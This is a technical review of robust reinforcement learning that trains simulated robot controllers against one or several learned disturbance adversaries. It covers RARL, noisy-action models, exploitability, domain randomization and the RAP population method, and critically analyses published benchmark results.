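# Training reinforcement learning policies against populations of disturbance adversaries

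## Learned disturbances and the game between agent and adversary

Robust reinforcement learning trains controllers to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Engineers usually train a robot's controller in a physics simulator, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damaging hardware. But no simulator matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be slicker, the torso may be heavier, or there may be wind that the simulator left out. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, call the resulting drop in performance the reality gap.

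One response is to make training harder by having the controller, or agent, learn alongside a second policy, the disturbance adversary. The adversary learns to push the agent off course, within fixed limits, and earns reward for lowering the agent's score. Since 2020 several groups have trained one agent against a population of separately parametrised adversaries, because an agent that learns to beat a single adversary often fails against others. These methods grew out of the simpler game with one agent and one adversary.

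### States, actions and returns

Hopper, a standard test problem, illustrates the terms state, action and reward. Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot, which has to hop forward without falling. At every time step the agent receives the state, here 11 numbers giving heights, joint angles and velocities. It then chooses an action, here three torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The simulator advances 0.008 seconds and returns a reward of 1 point for still being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques.

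A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In this work it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. A rollout is one simulated episode, which for Hopper lasts until the figure falls (torso below 0.7 metres, or tilted by more than 0.2 radians) or until 1,000 steps have passed. The return is the total reward over the rollout,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

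where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for a little less. Papers usually report the plain sum without discounting, which makes Hopper scores easy to read. A score of 3,600 means roughly that the figure stayed up for all 1,000 steps and averaged 2.6 metres per second.

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimate which actions turned out better than the policy's average in that situation, and adjust the network to make those actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the most common such method. PPO clips the training objective to remove any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically about 20%, in a single update.

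Three other simulated bodies recur alongside Hopper, all in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional runner and Walker2d is a two-dimensional walker, each with two legs and six motorised joints. Ant moves in three dimensions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, it has four legs, eight torques to control and, in the current version, a state of 105 numbers.

### Two ways to push an agent

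*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gave this line of work its usual form with a method called RARL. RARL's premise is that a modelling error acts on the robot much as an extra force would. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an additional force acts on the robot's foot against its direction of motion. An agent that withstands every force of a certain size should therefore withstand many modelling errors, including ones nobody thought to list.

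The RARL adversary applies forces at points the designers choose. In Hopper it applies a two-dimensional force to the foot, in Walker2d it pushes both feet, and in Half-Cheetah it pushes both feet and the torso. The adversary sees the same state as the agent but can act in ways the agent cannot. For example, it can drag the hopper's foot sideways with an external force, which the joint motors cannot do. Pinto and colleagues set the difficulty through the maximum force. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always knock the agent over, and the agent learns nothing useful.

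The other common design puts the disturbance into the agent's own motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined a noisy-action model in which the robot executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a ,$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ is the adversary's, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the adversary's share. They also studied a variant in which the adversary's action replaces the agent's outright with probability $\alpha$. They compare the replacement to a sudden shove and the blend to a constant interfering force, such as the pull of extra weight.

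In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) add the adversary's action to the agent's, so the robot executes $a+\alpha\bar a$. They clip the two actions separately, the agent's to ±1 and the adversary's to ±0.25, because if the simulator clipped only the sum, an agent could cancel the adversary by always holding its torques at the limit.

With the noisy-action model, the designer doesn't have to choose which body parts to disturb, and the model works for any robot with motors. But it covers a narrower range of disturbances. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an adversary limited to small changes in joint torque cannot reproduce a large change in torso mass or floor friction. Researchers most often test the finished agent on these larger changes.

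### The max-min objective

Both designs lead to the same kind of objective. With noisy actions in the additive form it reads

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r\big(s_t,\;a_t+\alpha\bar a_t\big)\;\Big|\;\pi_\theta,\bar\pi_\phi\right].$$

Here the agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ has network parameters $\theta$, and the adversary's policy $\bar\pi_\phi$ has parameters $\phi$. At step $t$ the state is $s_t$, the agent picks $a_t$ and the adversary picks $\bar a_t$. The reward function is $r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness of the rollouts. The symbols $\gamma$, $T$ and $\alpha$ are as before. For RARL's forces, the simulator takes $a_t$ and $\bar a_t$ as two separate inputs instead of their sum.

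In this expression, an agent's score is its return against the adversary that lowers that return the most, and training looks for the agent with the highest score. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever return the agent loses. An exact solution, if anyone could compute one, would carry a guarantee only against the adversaries that the chosen disturbance model allows. Robustness to a heavier torso or a slippery floor would still have to be tested empirically.

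Nobody computes the exact solution for a neural-network controller. Pinto and colleagues note that the exact methods they considered require too much computation as the set of possible actions grows, so RARL instead alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. Each round starts with the adversary frozen. Both act in a batch of rollouts, and a policy-gradient step (TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, in the original) updates the agent from its own actions and rewards. After a set number of these updates, the agent is frozen and the same kind of step updates the adversary on fresh rollouts, with the sign of every reward flipped. Pinto and colleagues ran 500 training iterations on the locomotion tasks.

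This procedure never finds the inner minimum, because the adversary takes some steps against the current agent, then the agent changes, and the adversary has to optimize against a different agent. As Vinitsky and colleagues point out, this makes the score during training hard to interpret, since a high return may come from a strong agent or a weak adversary.

The original results were still encouraging. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. With no disturbance at test time, the best RARL policy reached a return of 5,444 on Half-Cheetah, against 5,093 for the best policy trained without an adversary, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. On Hopper the two were about equal (3,590 and 3,614). When the torso's mass or the floor's friction changed, the RARL policies generally kept more of their return. They also performed better against a new adversary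 trained against them after their own training, although it pushed on the same body parts in the same way as the original adversary.

### Equilibria and exploitability

A toy game is enough to illustrate the game-theory terms for what can go wrong here. Before each rollout, a hopper commits to leaning forward or back, and the adversary commits to pushing from the front or from behind. The hopper gets a return of 10 if it leans into the push and 0 otherwise.

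A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. Against an adversary that always pushes from the front, the agent's best response is to lean forward. A pure strategy is a single fixed policy, such as "always lean forward". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies, with one policy drawn for each rollout. For example, the agent could toss a coin to choose between leaning forward and leaning backward.

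Either pure strategy guarantees the hopper only 0, since the adversary can always choose the other side. Tossing a coin guarantees it 5 on average. By the same reasoning, an adversary that tosses a coin limits any agent to 5 on average. The two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game, because one side would always do better to switch.

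Exploitability is how much an opponent could gain by being trained specifically against the finished agent. If the hopper trains against an adversary that happens to push only from the front, it learns to lean forward and earns a perfect training score of 10. A new adversary, trained from scratch against that hopper, learns to push from behind and reduces its score to 0. The hopper's exploitability is therefore 10, which the training score does not show. The coin-tossing hopper scores only 5, but no new adversary can reduce that score, so its exploitability is 0.

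In practice, researchers estimate exploitability by freezing the agent, training a fresh adversary against it, and recording how far the return falls. This drop is a lower bound on exploitability, since the fresh adversary may have trained badly and missed the worst attack.

Some control problems resemble the coin-toss game, though it isn't obvious that walking robots do. Tessler and colleagues proved that in some noisy-action problems, the best randomised policy guarantees a strictly higher return than any deterministic one. In their other model, where the adversary's action replaces the agent's with some probability, a deterministic policy is always enough. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that the general max-min problem therefore ranges over distributions of policies for both agent and adversary, while most methods search for one fixed agent and one fixed adversary.

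The networks in these methods usually randomise their actions by adding fresh noise at every time step, which is different from playing a mixed strategy. Independent pushes forwards and backwards largely cancel over a thousand steps, whereas a mixed strategy picks one direction at random and can hold it for the whole rollout.

### Domain randomization

The usual alternative dispenses with the adversary. In domain randomization the designer lists the physical quantities that might be wrong, picks a range for each, and draws new values for every rollout. For Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues multiplied the floor-contact friction and the torso mass by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3. In symbols, the minimum over adversaries gives way to an average over a vector of physical parameters $\xi$:

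$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\text{return of }\pi_\theta\text{ under physics }\xi\right].$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no opponent that adapts to the agent, so the agent tends to be easier to train. But the designer has to know what to vary and by how much, and an agent can earn a good average reward while doing badly in part of the range.

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared domain randomization and RARL on a cart that balances a pole, with 20 training runs per method. Performance was measured as cost, where lower is better. In the worst of the altered-mass tests, domain randomization did best at 11.8, against 19.4 for plain training and 21.9 for RARL. Under a strong constant sideways force, domain randomization did worst at 53.6, against 28.8 for plain training and 28.5 for RARL. Training on varied masses helped when the mass changed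 but seems to have hurt badly under the force. RARL was barely distinguishable from plain training on this task. On a harder version with two linked poles, however, RARL had the lowest cost of the six comparison methods at the higher force levels.

### One adversary is still the norm

Populations have been available since 2020, but much new work still trains against a single adversary. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, applied RARL to a simulated small aircraft that must follow a looping path in wind. Their adversary alters six aerodynamic coefficients, within limits on how much and how fast they can change. After 500 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers strayed from the path by 4.2 metres on average, compared with 4.9 metres for controllers trained on random changes within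 the same limits. After only 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers did worse, at 5.8 metres compared with 4.8. The adversary used in these tests had trained against a separate, conventional controller, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how far an adversary trained against the finished agent could push it off the path.

Lee and Lee also use one adversary. Their method rewards the adversary for the cost it causes relative to the force it applies, which discourages the oversized pushes that destabilise training.

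Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, call RARL "a dominant paradigm" and address the same instability by changing the adversary's reward. The adversary loses reward when the agent is already close to falling, which encourages it to disturb the agent while recovery is still possible instead of causing the final fall. Unlike the aircraft study, theirs freezes each trained agent and trains an adversary specifically against it. Against these adversaries, their agent averaged a return of 300 on a running task for a two-legged walker, compared with 258 for the RARL agent. With five training runs per method and a standard deviation of about 50 in each group, the difference is suggestive at best. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lee and Lee included a method with a population of adversaries in their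 comparisons.

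## Why an agent overfits to one adversary

The argument for training against several adversaries began with a thought experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues, in which a robot learns to walk east while an adversary supplies a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to push north at every step and walks well. When the wind stops, the robot still pushes north and may topple. If the wind starts blowing from the south, the robot and the wind both push north.

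### Steady winds and random gusts

The fresh noise in the adversary's actions doesn't solve the problem, because random gusts largely cancel over a rollout. If the push at each step comes from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the total over $T$ steps is roughly

$$mT \pm s\sqrt{T}.$$

With $m=0$, $s=1$ and $T=1000$, the gusts add up to about 32 units in one direction or the other, while a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to 1,000. So the agent can lean against a predictable wind when $s$ is small, and learns that gusts cancel out when $s$ is large. No choice of $m$ and $s$ gives a strong, steady wind from a side that the agent can't know in advance.

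A deterministic adversary could try to get around this by making the wind depend on the state, but the agent sees the same state and can learn the same rule. For example, the adversary could push north whenever the robot has drifted north of its line, and south whenever it has drifted south. Tiny random differences in the starting position would then decide which way the wind blows for the whole rollout, but the agent could still learn to predict the direction from the robot's drift. If the adversary's push in some state is $\bar a$, the agent never has to prepare for $-\bar a$ there, although the disturbance limits allow both.

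Lee and Lee ran an experiment that comes close to testing the claim about noise. They trained a pole-balancing controller under a sideways force drawn afresh at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 units, and then tested it under a constant force. On the single pole, the noise hurt performance, with a cost of 41.0 under the strongest constant force (6 units), against 28.8 for plain training. With two linked poles, the noise-trained controller had the lowest cost of the six comparison methods for constant forces up to 2 units. But it was also much better with no force at all (a cost of 0.91, against roughly 2.4 for plain training), so the noise seems to have helped it learn a hard balancing task in general, perhaps by showing it more near-falls. Independent noise can therefore be useful in training, even though it can't represent a steady wind from an unknown side.

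### A game with a safe option

The coin-toss game in the previous section gave the hopper only two choices, both gambles. Real robots can often do something more cautious, such as widening their stance and slowing down. The wind example becomes a small game if the agent can lean north, lean south, or brace. The entries are the agent's returns.

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
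| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Brace | 7 | 7 |

Against an adversary that always sends a north wind, an agent earns a return of 10 by leaning north and 7 by bracing. Training therefore steers the agent away from bracing, which is the safe policy, and the training score rises. If a new adversary then sends a south wind, the agent's return falls to 0.

If both sides must choose a single fixed policy, the order of choosing matters:

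$$\max_{\text{agent}}\min_{\text{wind}} = 7, \qquad \min_{\text{wind}}\max_{\text{agent}} = 10.$$

The agent does best by bracing if it commits first, which guarantees it 7. If the adversary commits to a wind direction first, the agent leans into the wind and gets 10. A pure equilibrium would require these two numbers to be equal, so this game has none. The table also shows this, because the adversary gains by switching sides if the agent leans into the wind, and an agent that braces against a fixed wind gains by leaning instead.

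Now let the wind come from the north with probability $p$, drawn once per rollout. Leaning north earns $10p$ on average, leaning south earns $10(1-p)$, and bracing earns 7. Bracing is the best response when neither lean beats it, which means

$$10p\le 7 \quad\text{and}\quad 10(1-p)\le 7, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.3\le p\le 0.7.$$

This is a wide range, so the mixture doesn't have to be finely balanced. If three adversaries are drawn equally often, and two send a north wind and one a south wind, then $p=0.67$. Leaning north earns 6.7 on average, so the agent does better by bracing, which earns 7 in either wind. Once the agent braces, no adversary gains by switching wind direction.

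In this game only the adversary has to randomise. The agent can play one fixed policy, which suits engineers who want to deploy a single network. In some other games without a pure equilibrium, the agent has to randomise instead. Vinitsky and colleagues cite one such game from the appendix of Tessler and colleagues. It has one state, both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the blended action, $((1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a)^2$. The agent wants the blend to be far from zero in either direction. If it always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and holds the reward to $(1-2\alpha)^2$, which is 0.25 for $\alpha=0.25$. If the agent picks 1 or −1 by coin toss, the adversary can't predict the sign, so its best choice is 0. The agent then gets $(1-\alpha)^2$, or about 0.56.

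In Tessler and colleagues' game, the agent needs to randomise and the adversary doesn't. Adding adversaries would not raise the payoff a deterministic agent can guarantee, because one well-chosen opponent already limits it to 0.25. So the absence of a pure equilibrium isn't by itself a reason to use a population of adversaries. The argument for a population also depends on the problem resembling the wind game, where a single cautious policy does well against every opponent. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, avoid the question by looking for an equilibrium in which both sides may play mixed strategies.

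The wind game also exaggerates the difficulty in one respect. Its agent commits to a move before it feels the wind, while a walking robot can notice that it is drifting and correct. How much this helps depends on the agent's memory. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained see only the current observation and their own previous action, so they cannot work out over several steps which adversary they are facing. An agent with a longer memory might brace for a moment, identify the wind, and then lean into it for a return closer to 10.

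### Missing mixtures, cycles and weak adversaries

An agent could overfit to one adversary for at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) lists much the same obstacles for agents that learn by playing each other: a network that can't represent the optimal policy, cycles, and local minima.

The wind argument is that an adversary network with fresh Gaussian noise at each step can't represent a wind that blows north for one whole rollout and south for the next. If that is the only problem, any method that supplies such a mixture should solve it, including a single adversary that receives a random number at the start of each rollout. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open.

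Cycling is a problem with the learning process. In the wind game, the agent learns to lean north, the adversary responds with a south wind, the agent learns to lean south, and so on. Over a full cycle, the wind may come from each side half the time, and the best response to that whole history is to brace. But an agent that trains only on the latest wind always gets more reward by leaning.

Cycles can occur even when both players are able to represent the equilibrium. *ApproxED* (2023) gives a very simple example, in which one player picks a number $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to lower it. The pair $x=y=0$ is an equilibrium in pure strategies. If both players follow their gradients, however, then

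$$\dot x = y,\qquad \dot y=-x,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2xy-2xy=0,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over training time. The distance from the equilibrium never shrinks, and the players circle it forever. Each time $x$ changes sign, the other player has to relearn its response. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) establishes similar behaviour for a standard family of learning rules in zero-sum games. As *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) explains, play averaged over time can approach an equilibrium even while the current policies keep cycling. This makes it natural to keep old adversaries and train on them too.

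A recent test produced evidence against that remedy. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained controllers that steer two simulated wind turbines, with an adversary that falsifies the sensor readings. In one scheme, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In another, it trained against adversaries drawn uniformly from all earlier ones. Quick and colleagues then ran every controller against every adversary from the same scheme. Forgetting was clear in the latest-only scheme. The round 6 controller could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the round 9 controller did badly even with perfect sensors.

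Even so, the best controller in the final comparison came from the latest-only scheme. In its worst pairing, it produced 8% more power than turbines without coordinated steering, while the other controllers' worst cases included losses of 32% and 39%. The experiment was small, with five wind conditions per pairing, and false sensor readings are a different kind of attack from physical pushes. The scheme that kept old adversaries also had to divide the same 250,000 steps per round among a growing number of them. But the result shows that keeping old adversaries isn't always better, even where forgetting clearly occurs.

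The remaining explanation is that the adversary is weak. Gradient methods mostly try disturbances close to the current ones, so an adversary can settle on a mild disturbance even when a much more harmful one exists. If so, a population could help merely by providing more attempts. If one training attempt has a 30% chance of producing a strong adversary, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one.

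Finding a strong adversary seems to be hard. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained an adversary that alters what the agent observes, using 432 combinations of training settings against each of six defended agents. The most damaging 5% of combinations for each agent overlapped little with those for the others, so settings that produce a strong adversary against one agent often produce a weak one against another. In a disturbance game, the agent changes throughout training, and the best settings for the adversary may change with it.

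Some evidence also suggests that missing mixtures are not the full explanation. Wu and colleagues point to work by Zhang and others in which RARL was unstable even on linear-quadratic problems, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Under standard conditions, these problems have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the adversary doesn't need a mixture. Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a compelling theory of why several adversaries help. They suggest that using several may better approximate a mixed equilibrium and may also improve the chance of finding one strong adversary.

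### Swapping adversaries between runs

The most direct evidence of overfitting is a 2020 experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues. They repeated the same training with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random starting weights and noise. They then froze the policies and tested each agent against the adversaries from every run, with 20 trials per pairing. In the resulting grid of agents against adversaries, the diagonal shows how each agent did against the adversaries it trained with.

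Agents trained against one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries at once did about as well against other runs' adversaries as against their own.

The design goes back to Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, who swapped partners between independently trained pairs of game-playing agents. They summarised each grid as the proportional loss

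$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average score on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it. In a small laser-tag game the loss was 34.2%. In two other games they saw no such problem, presumably because those games needed little coordination. So overfitting to a training partner is common but not universal.

The single-adversary result is surprising for a zero-sum game, because the agent's own adversary trained for the entire run to lower the agent's return, yet adversaries that had never met the agent lowered it much further. The agent's own adversary must have been far from the strongest one available. A lack of mixed strategies can't alone explain this, because a deterministic adversary can produce a steady south wind, which is enough to topple an agent that leans north. The adversary must also have learned poorly, either because the agent kept changing or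 because the adversary got stuck. Vinitsky and colleagues likewise conclude that training had reached a poor local optimum.

The single-adversary agents did badly against adversaries from any other seed, so they seem to have adapted to peculiarities of their own opponents. A random choice between a north and a south wind in each run probably doesn't explain this, because about half the swaps would then have paired an agent with a wind it already knew. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar specialisation to attack strength. Agents trained at one constant strength coped well with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger attacks, while agents trained at randomly drawn strengths were robust over a wider range.

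### How much the swap proves

The good result for three adversaries is harder to interpret than the bad result for one. Each square in the single-adversary grid shows the agent's return against one adversary, but each square in the three-adversary grid is an average over the three adversaries from a run. If an agent earned 3,000 against two of them and only 300 against the third, the square would show a respectable-looking 2,100.

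Andam and colleagues found this problem when they ranked five agents by mean or median return over 432 attackers. An agent with catastrophic failures came first, ahead of one that had none. They recommend reporting the minimum, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. For the seed swap, the natural fix would be to show the lowest of the three returns in each square. Averaging can't explain the whole contrast, though. If the three-adversary agents had collapsed against every unfamiliar adversary, as the single-adversary agents did, their averages would have collapsed too.

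A more serious worry is that the three adversaries may have been weaker than a single one. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of simulation fixed, so each adversary in a group of three took part in only about a third of the rollouts. An agent can easily look robust against undertrained opponents. They acknowledge this, and reply that the same agents also did better when the robot's mass and friction changed. That is evidence of a real improvement, but the adversaries probably couldn't have produced those changes, so it is little evidence of how a strong adversary would fare against these agents. The transfer scores are also averages. On Hopper, the three-adversary agents earned about 2,200 on five of the eight held-out friction tests and only about 600 on the other three.

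In the published grids, each agent faces only adversaries from its own kind of training. It would be more informative to test the three-adversary agents against adversaries from the single-adversary runs, which had a full share of the training. If the agents still held up, weak opponents would be a much less likely explanation for their robustness.

Even that test would use borrowed adversaries, which were not trained to find this particular agent's weaknesses. A bad score would prove that the agent is exploitable, but a good score would be much weaker evidence that it is robust. Czempin and Gleave draw the same distinction between the seed swap and their own experiments, in which they train new attackers against each finished agent. They cite earlier work by Gleave and others in which an agent learned to withstand one specially trained opponent, but the same attack still succeeded when repeated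 with a new opponent.

Czempin and Gleave's own results suggest how different the two tests can be. Their experiments used two-player games, including a laser-tag game in which agents trained against as many as 80 opponents. A new attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat these agents as to beat agents trained by self-play, in which an agent plays against itself. But attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Laser tag probably allows a wider variety of strategies than small pushes on a hopper's joints, so a disturbance adversary might find fewer weaknesses to exploit.

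## Sampling uniformly from a population

In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed a remedy that slightly changes the single-adversary game. Their method, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), trains several adversaries alongside the agent and picks one at random for each rollout.

### How RAP works

RAP starts with one agent network and $n$ adversary networks, each with its own random starting weights. In the main experiments $n$ is three or five. Training repeats these steps:

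1. Pick one adversary, each with probability $1/n$.
2. Run a rollout in which the agent and the chosen adversary both act at every step, until the robot falls or time runs out.
3. Record the rollout twice, once for the agent with the ordinary rewards and once for the adversary with the sign of every reward flipped.
4. After collecting a full batch of rollouts, update the agent with PPO on all of them, and update each adversary with PPO on only the rollouts in which it took part.

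With the separate limits described earlier (±1 for the agent's torques, ±0.25 for the adversary's), a motor that the agent runs at full power delivers a torque between 0.75 and 1.25, depending on the adversary. The adversary can therefore weaken a large torque but can only reverse one smaller than 0.25.

Training ran for 700 batches of 100,000 simulated steps each, or 70 million steps. Each of three adversaries takes part in about a third of the rollouts but may not collect a third of the data. An adversary that topples the hopper after 100 steps collects a tenth as much experience per rollout as one that leaves it standing for 1,000. The most damaging adversary may therefore have the least data to learn from.

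RARL freezes one side while the other learns, whereas RAP updates every network at the end of each batch. With $n=1$, RAP becomes a single-adversary method, which the experiments use as the baseline. This is a cleaner comparison than RARL would be, because the type of disturbance and the update schedule stay the same.

### The exact optimum doesn't change

Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the agent's expected return when the agent has parameters $\theta$ and the adversary has parameters $\phi$. RAP's objective is

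$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\phi_i).$$

The agent tries to raise its average return over the $n$ adversaries, while each adversary tries to lower the return in its own rollouts.

This looks like a harder test than facing one adversary, but its exact solution is the same. For a fixed agent, each adversary's parameters appear in only one term of the sum, so each term can reach its minimum independently of the others:

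$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\phi_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\phi_i}J(\theta,\phi_i)=\min_{\phi}J(\theta,\phi).$$

The last step holds because all the adversaries choose from the same set of policies, so all $n$ minima are equal. If the worst possible disturbance lowers an agent's return to 500, every adversary will find that disturbance (or another one just as bad), and the average will be 500. Every agent gets the same score under both objectives, so the same agent is best under both. Sampling the adversaries with unequal probabilities wouldn't change this.

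Any benefit from a population must therefore arise because nobody solves the inner problem exactly. One possibility is that several adversaries approximate a mixed strategy. The derivation above assumes that the adversaries respond after the agent has committed to a policy. If the adversaries commit first, their number can matter. In the wind game from the previous section, the agent earns 10 if a single adversary commits first, but only 7 if the agent commits first. With two adversaries, the agent earns 7 in either order, because they can send one wind from each side, and the agent's best response is then to brace. Real training lies between the two orders, since both sides learn at once in small steps.

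Picking adversaries with equal odds restricts the available mixtures. If bracing earned only 5.5, the agent would brace only when the north wind's probability was between 0.45 and 0.55. Two adversaries can split evenly between the winds, which would make the agent brace. Three can get no closer to even than two against one, and leaning into the more common wind then earns 6.7, so three adversaries are worse than two in this version of the game.

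It's also unclear why the adversaries would spread out. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that if the agent overfits to one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness, but all the adversaries can exploit it. If the agent leans north, every adversary does better by sending a south wind, so they might all switch together and recreate the single-adversary problem. The objective doesn't reward an adversary for differing from the others, and RAP relies on random starting weights and noisy gradient estimates to keep them different.

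The other main possibility is that a larger population is more likely to include a strong adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct. They also ask whether these games satisfy geometric conditions, described by Czarnecki and others, under which training against many opponents ensures gradual improvement.

Because training is inexact, the uniform average can also be higher for an agent whose worst case is far worse. Suppose one agent earns 3,500 against two adversaries and 200 against the third, while another earns 2,300 against all three. The first scores higher under RAP's objective because its average is 2,400. This couldn't happen with exact adversaries, since all three would find the attack that holds the first agent to 200. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest training on only the strongest adversaries as a possible extension.

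### The 2020 benchmark

The experiments used Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, with zero, one, three or five adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues chose training settings such as the learning rate by testing agents on a validation grid of scaled torso masses and friction coefficients. For Hopper, both multipliers ranged from 0.7 to 1.3. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, the mass multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction multiplier from 0.1 to 0.9, so the surfaces were always more slippery than normal.

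After choosing the settings, they trained ten agents per method from different seeds and ran each on eight held-out tests, with 20 rollouts per test. Each test gives some surfaces the highest friction in the validation range and the rest the lowest. In one Hopper test, the floor and thigh have high friction, while the torso, lower leg and foot have low friction. The tests don't change any masses or include an adversary, so they measure transfer to unfamiliar physics rather than worst-case performance.

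The mean returns over the eight held-out tests were:

| | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the return by 75% on Hopper, 7% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant. Training against five raised it by 71% on Hopper and 13% on Half-Cheetah, with no gain on Ant. Domain randomization, which trained directly on the validation ranges, scored 1,636 on Hopper, 3,656 on Half-Cheetah and 3,613 on Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues traced its poor Half-Cheetah result to the friction range. When they changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on Half-Cheetah.

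A single adversary helped little on the validation grid. On Hopper, it slightly lowered the mean return, from 1,182 to 1,094, while three adversaries raised it to 2,039. This seems to conflict with RARL's encouraging 2017 results, but Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that RARL benefited from its hand-picked points of attack. If so, a population may matter more when the designers haven't already chosen a weak point for the adversary to attack.

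Tuning each method separately is fair in principle, but the search used only one seed per candidate setting. Hopper's two candidate learning rates differed by a factor of ten, and its returns vary a lot between runs, so one lucky run could have decided which learning rate a method got. This may explain some of the gap between one and three adversaries.

### Where the gains came from

The averages hide large differences between tests. On Hopper and Ant, the eight tests fall into two distinct groups:

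| Mean return | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, five tests | 420 | 1,166 | 2,192 | 2,148 |
| Hopper, other three tests | 557 | 497 | 603 | 590 |
| Ant, four easier tests | 5,255 | 5,555 | 5,770 | 5,683 |
| Ant, four harder tests | 563 | 850 | 773 | 725 |

All of Hopper's improvement comes from the first five tests. On the other three, agents trained against a population did about as well as agents trained with no adversary. Returns near 600 mean that the hopper usually falls early, since a good hopper earns 3.6 points per step and would reach 600 in about 170 of the 1,000 steps.

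The foot's friction seems to explain the split. The three bad tests are exactly the ones with a high-friction foot, assuming the labels are swapped on the last two tests in the results table, which are listed out of order. The friction of the other surfaces hardly matters. With a low-friction foot, for instance, three-adversary agents earned 2,210 on a low-friction floor and 2,240 on a high-friction one. So the eight Hopper tests are closer to two tests, one repeated five times and the other three times.

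This changes the comparison with domain randomization, which earned between 1,560 and 1,710 on every Hopper test. The overall averages are close, at 1,636 for domain randomization and 1,598 for three adversaries. But if the low-friction foot and the high-friction foot count equally, domain randomization averages about 1,650 and three adversaries about 1,400. In the worst test, three adversaries earned only 600, compared with 1,560 for domain randomization, even though the adversarial method aims to improve the worst case.

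The gain on the five good tests does look real. In a typical one, agents trained against one adversary earned 1,170 with a standard deviation of 570, and agents trained against three earned 2,210 with a standard deviation of 630. If those spreads describe differences between the ten trained agents, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{570^2+630^2}{10}}\approx 270,$$

so the gap of 1,040 is nearly four standard errors. The other four tests don't add much confidence, because they put the same agents in almost the same situation.

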